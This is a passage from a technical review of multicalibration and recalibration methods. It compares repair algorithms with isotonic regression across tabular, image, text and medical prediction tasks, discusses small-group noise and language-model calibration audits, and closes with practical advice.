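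Hansen and colleagues conclude that repair brought small networks no statistically significant improvement on tabular data. This fairly describes four of the datasets, but on the mortgage data they report a noticeable gain, most of which isotonic regression also achieved. Models that started out badly calibrated gained much more from repair, though isotonic regression often came close to the repairs or beat them there too. Isotonic regression also has no settings to tune, while the best settings for the repairs varied by dataset and model.

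Some of the repaired models were almost useless. The 2018 algorithm's accuracy of 61.5% on income is barely better than the 59% from predicting "no" for everyone. The search allowed the algorithm to use all the training data for repair, starting from a constant prediction of 1/2, and chose among the results by worst-group error alone. The algorithm gave almost identical results for five of the six models on the income task, so the search had almost certainly chosen that option. As with the constant prediction for the hospital, a low multicalibration error does not make a predictor useful. Choosing a repair by its loss on held-out data, or setting a minimum accuracy, is safer.

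Holding data back for repair can also lower accuracy. For the small network on mortgages, the worst-group error was lowest when 40% of the training data went to repair, but accuracy was about two percentage points lower than at 10%, where it was highest. Reusing the training data for repair avoids this loss but can increase the worst-group error, which rose by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models on the default data.

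### Different groups, different answers

Hansen and colleagues repeated the tabular experiments with a second list of groups and reached mostly the same conclusions, but their results for logistic regression depended heavily on the list. On income, its worst-group error rose from 0.063 to 0.116 when the groups included part-time and full-time workers. The 2018 algorithm lowered it to 0.038 with no loss of accuracy, while isotonic regression lowered it only to 0.105. On mortgages, the error fell from 0.168 to 0.026 after repair, and accuracy rose from 82.7% to 86.2%.

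These gains fit the theory, because isotonic regression has to give the same prediction to everyone with the same score. The random forest, which can represent more complicated patterns than logistic regression, had an error of only 0.035 on the same income groups.

The second list also shows the problem with small groups. For medical visits, one of the new groups had 124 people, only about 25 of whom would have been in the test set. The worst-group ECE was between 0.26 and 0.30 for the small network, the random forest and logistic regression. In a group of 25 with evenly spread predictions, even a perfect predictor would have an ECE of about 0.2 by chance, so noise may account for much of the measured error.

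### Larger gains on images and text

Repair helped more often on images and text. The models there were much larger, with up to about 90 million parameters, and each dataset had at least 200,000 cases.

| Model and task | Plain training | 2018 algorithm | Game-based repair | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, tumour tissue | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| DenseNet, tumour tissue | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.055 | 0.047 |
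| Vision transformer, hair colour | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.057 |
| ResNet, hair colour | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.051 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.078 |

The 2018 algorithm cut the worst-group error by at least half in four of the six cases, and changed accuracy by between −1.9 and +1.3 percentage points. Isotonic regression improved on plain training in four cases and gave the best result on toxic comments.

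Part of the gain on tumour tissue may come from extra information. The groups there were hospitals and individual tissue slides, and the share of images with a tumour ranged from under 1% on some slides to 93% on another. The repair algorithm used a record of which slide each image came from, while the network had only the image. Someone using the model at a new hospital would not have this advantage.

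### What the comparison says about the theory

These results are consistent with the idea that minimizing loss over neural networks gives multicalibration, but they are weak evidence for the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues. The theorem covers every auditor that a network of a given size can compute. Hansen and colleagues checked at most 20 simple groups, so a model could pass their audit and still be miscalibrated on a slightly more complicated group.

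Logistic regression and random forests did about as well as small networks on the original groups. Logistic regression may have done well because many of the groups were defined by the model's own features. Its first-order condition makes the average prediction in such a group nearly correct, and if the features also predict the outcome in a fairly regular way, little miscalibration remains. Closure under repair cannot explain the result, because logistic regression is not closed under repair.

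The failures on images do not refute the theorem either, because it concerns the lowest expected loss over the population, while these networks were trained with five to fifty passes over limited datasets. Hansen and colleagues also chose the settings of their tabular models by accuracy instead of loss. A direct test would need to estimate how far each model's loss is from the lowest in its class and then audit the model with a rich class of functions. The computational limits described in the last section would soon restrict such a test.

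The study also tested only two kinds of repair, so its finding that repair seldom helps on tabular data may not extend to the newer methods based on boosted trees. Those methods beat the 2018 algorithm in benchmarks by Tax and colleagues.

### Smaller and more numerous groups

In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025) extended the comparison to 80 tasks, predicting income and employment from census data for ten US states and four survey years. They used up to 81 groups, as many as 55 of which each held less than 0.25% of the population.

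With so many small groups, changing how a neural network was trained could improve on plain training. The most successful change was Mixup, which replaces the training cases with weighted averages of random pairs. Two cases (x, y) and (x′, y′) are combined into one with features tx + (1 − t)x′ and label ty + (1 − t)y′, where t is a random weight. Combining Mixup with multicalibration repair improved the ratio of balanced accuracy to multicalibration violation by up to 14% on average. Fair Mixup, a version designed to protect minority groups, usually made results worse.

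This differs from the finding of Hansen and colleagues that small networks are hard to improve on tabular data. One likely reason is the smaller groups. Another is that Halevy and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best balanced accuracy on validation data, which may not have had the lowest loss, so their baseline may have been easier to beat.

### Audits in medicine

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, also found gains on tabular data. They trained logistic regressions and tree ensembles to predict which emergency patients two Boston hospitals would admit, and measured the average ECE over groups that combine race or ethnicity with gender.

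| Correction | First hospital, 160,016 visits | Second hospital, 22,222 visits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Repair by race or ethnicity and by gender separately | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Repair for the combined groups | 0.065 | 0.080 |

The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients, changed by at most 0.01. The results support choosing combined groups when those are the groups that matter. They don't show that multicalibration was necessary, because the experiment did not include isotonic regression or Platt scaling. Part of the remaining error is probably noise, because the first hospital had only 427 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Splitting these by gender and holding out half the data left only about 100 test cases for each gender.

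Modenesi and colleagues found that recalibration was enough in some cases but not in others. They audited APACHE IVa, an established score for the risk of death in intensive care, on 20,923 stays at 40 hospitals. It predicted a death rate of 11.0%, but the actual rate was 8.1%. Much of the error came from a low-risk set containing half of the patients, where the predicted death rate was 5.4% and the actual rate was 2.4%. A boosted-tree model trained on other hospitals and recalibrated with Platt scaling had no detectable error in any of the three sets they could test. In the low-risk set, they could rule out an average error above 1.1 percentage points. They could not compare Hispanic and White patients because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in the equivalent of about four hospitals.

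Two recalibrated chest X-ray classifiers did worse. Neither had detectable calibration error overall, but both underestimated the chance of fluid around the lung by 23 to 28 percentage points on a subset containing 3% of the images. This agrees with Hansen and colleagues' finding that large image models can need more than plain training.

In a third audit, the main problem was the label the model had been trained to predict. A commercial score used to select patients for extra care had been trained to predict costs, and researchers had shown in 2019 that it understated the needs of Black patients. Modenesi and colleagues used a synthetic version of the data and recalibrated the score to predict the number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was then 1.35 conditions, compared with 1.36 observed, but it was 0.78 too low among the third of patient-years with hypertension and many earlier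 conditions. A simple penalized linear regression trained directly on the number of conditions did better, with no detectable error in any set.

Other medical audits are harder to interpret. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths in intensive care, found calibration gaps of +0.024 among 895 Black patients and −0.030 among 1,826 patients of other or unknown race. If each gap is the difference between the average prediction and the death rate, and about 12% of each group died, the gaps are about 2.2 and 4.0 standard errors from zero. The study did not adjust for the number of groups, and in an audit of many groups the gap for Black patients could easily be due to chance. The other gap is probably real.

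*Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* measured calibration by the average distance between predicted and observed probabilities. For a standard survival model, this index was 0.518 for Black patients and 0.437 overall. Training that gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss lowered the index to 0.299 for Black patients, but lowered the overall index only slightly, to 0.427. The original model was badly calibrated overall, and such models have the most to gain from correction.

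Common data preparation steps can also cause a model with low training loss to be miscalibrated. Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, balanced the two outcomes in their training data because delayed discharges were rare. A model trained on balanced data overestimates the probability of delay for real patients, so it needs recalibration. They recalibrated with Platt scaling, and report that bias mitigation made calibration more equal between groups, especially groups defined by housing instability in the patient's area.

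### Audits of language models

An audit of a language model can take as input the question, the model's reasoning and its answer. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) defines groups using these three inputs, such as all medical questions, and aims to multicalibrate a score for each answer's reliability.

There is less evidence on plainly trained language models than on models for tabular data. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were well calibrated, but only on whole sets of questions. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examined eight families of models in over 100 languages and found that calibration differed systematically between English and other languages. It suggests that this is because training mostly on English shapes the final layer, and it compares ways of taking confidence from earlier layers instead. Good calibration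 on English questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in other languages, and an audit should treat each important language as a group.

### When plain training is likely to be enough

The choice depends mostly on the kind of model, the groups and the amount of fresh data:

- For a small neural network or random forest on tabular data, plain training is a good first choice if the groups are few, large and easy to define from the features. An audit on held-out data should confirm it.
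- Logistic regression needs more care. If an audit finds errors in particular groups, adding product terms or switching to a more flexible model may fix them without a separate repair.
- If the model does not output real probabilities, or the training data had an artificial balance of outcomes, try Platt scaling or isotonic regression first. Both are cheap, but the groups need another audit afterwards.
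- For large vision and language models, expect to need recalibration on fresh data from the population where the model will be used. If errors in different groups then point in opposite directions, a multicalibration repair is worth trying.
- If the label measures the wrong thing, change the label before correcting the predictions.

There may be too little data on very small groups to choose between these options. When the event rate is 20%, detecting an average bias of 0.05 at 3 standard errors takes about 600 cases. Checking ten ranges of predictions separately takes roughly ten times as many.
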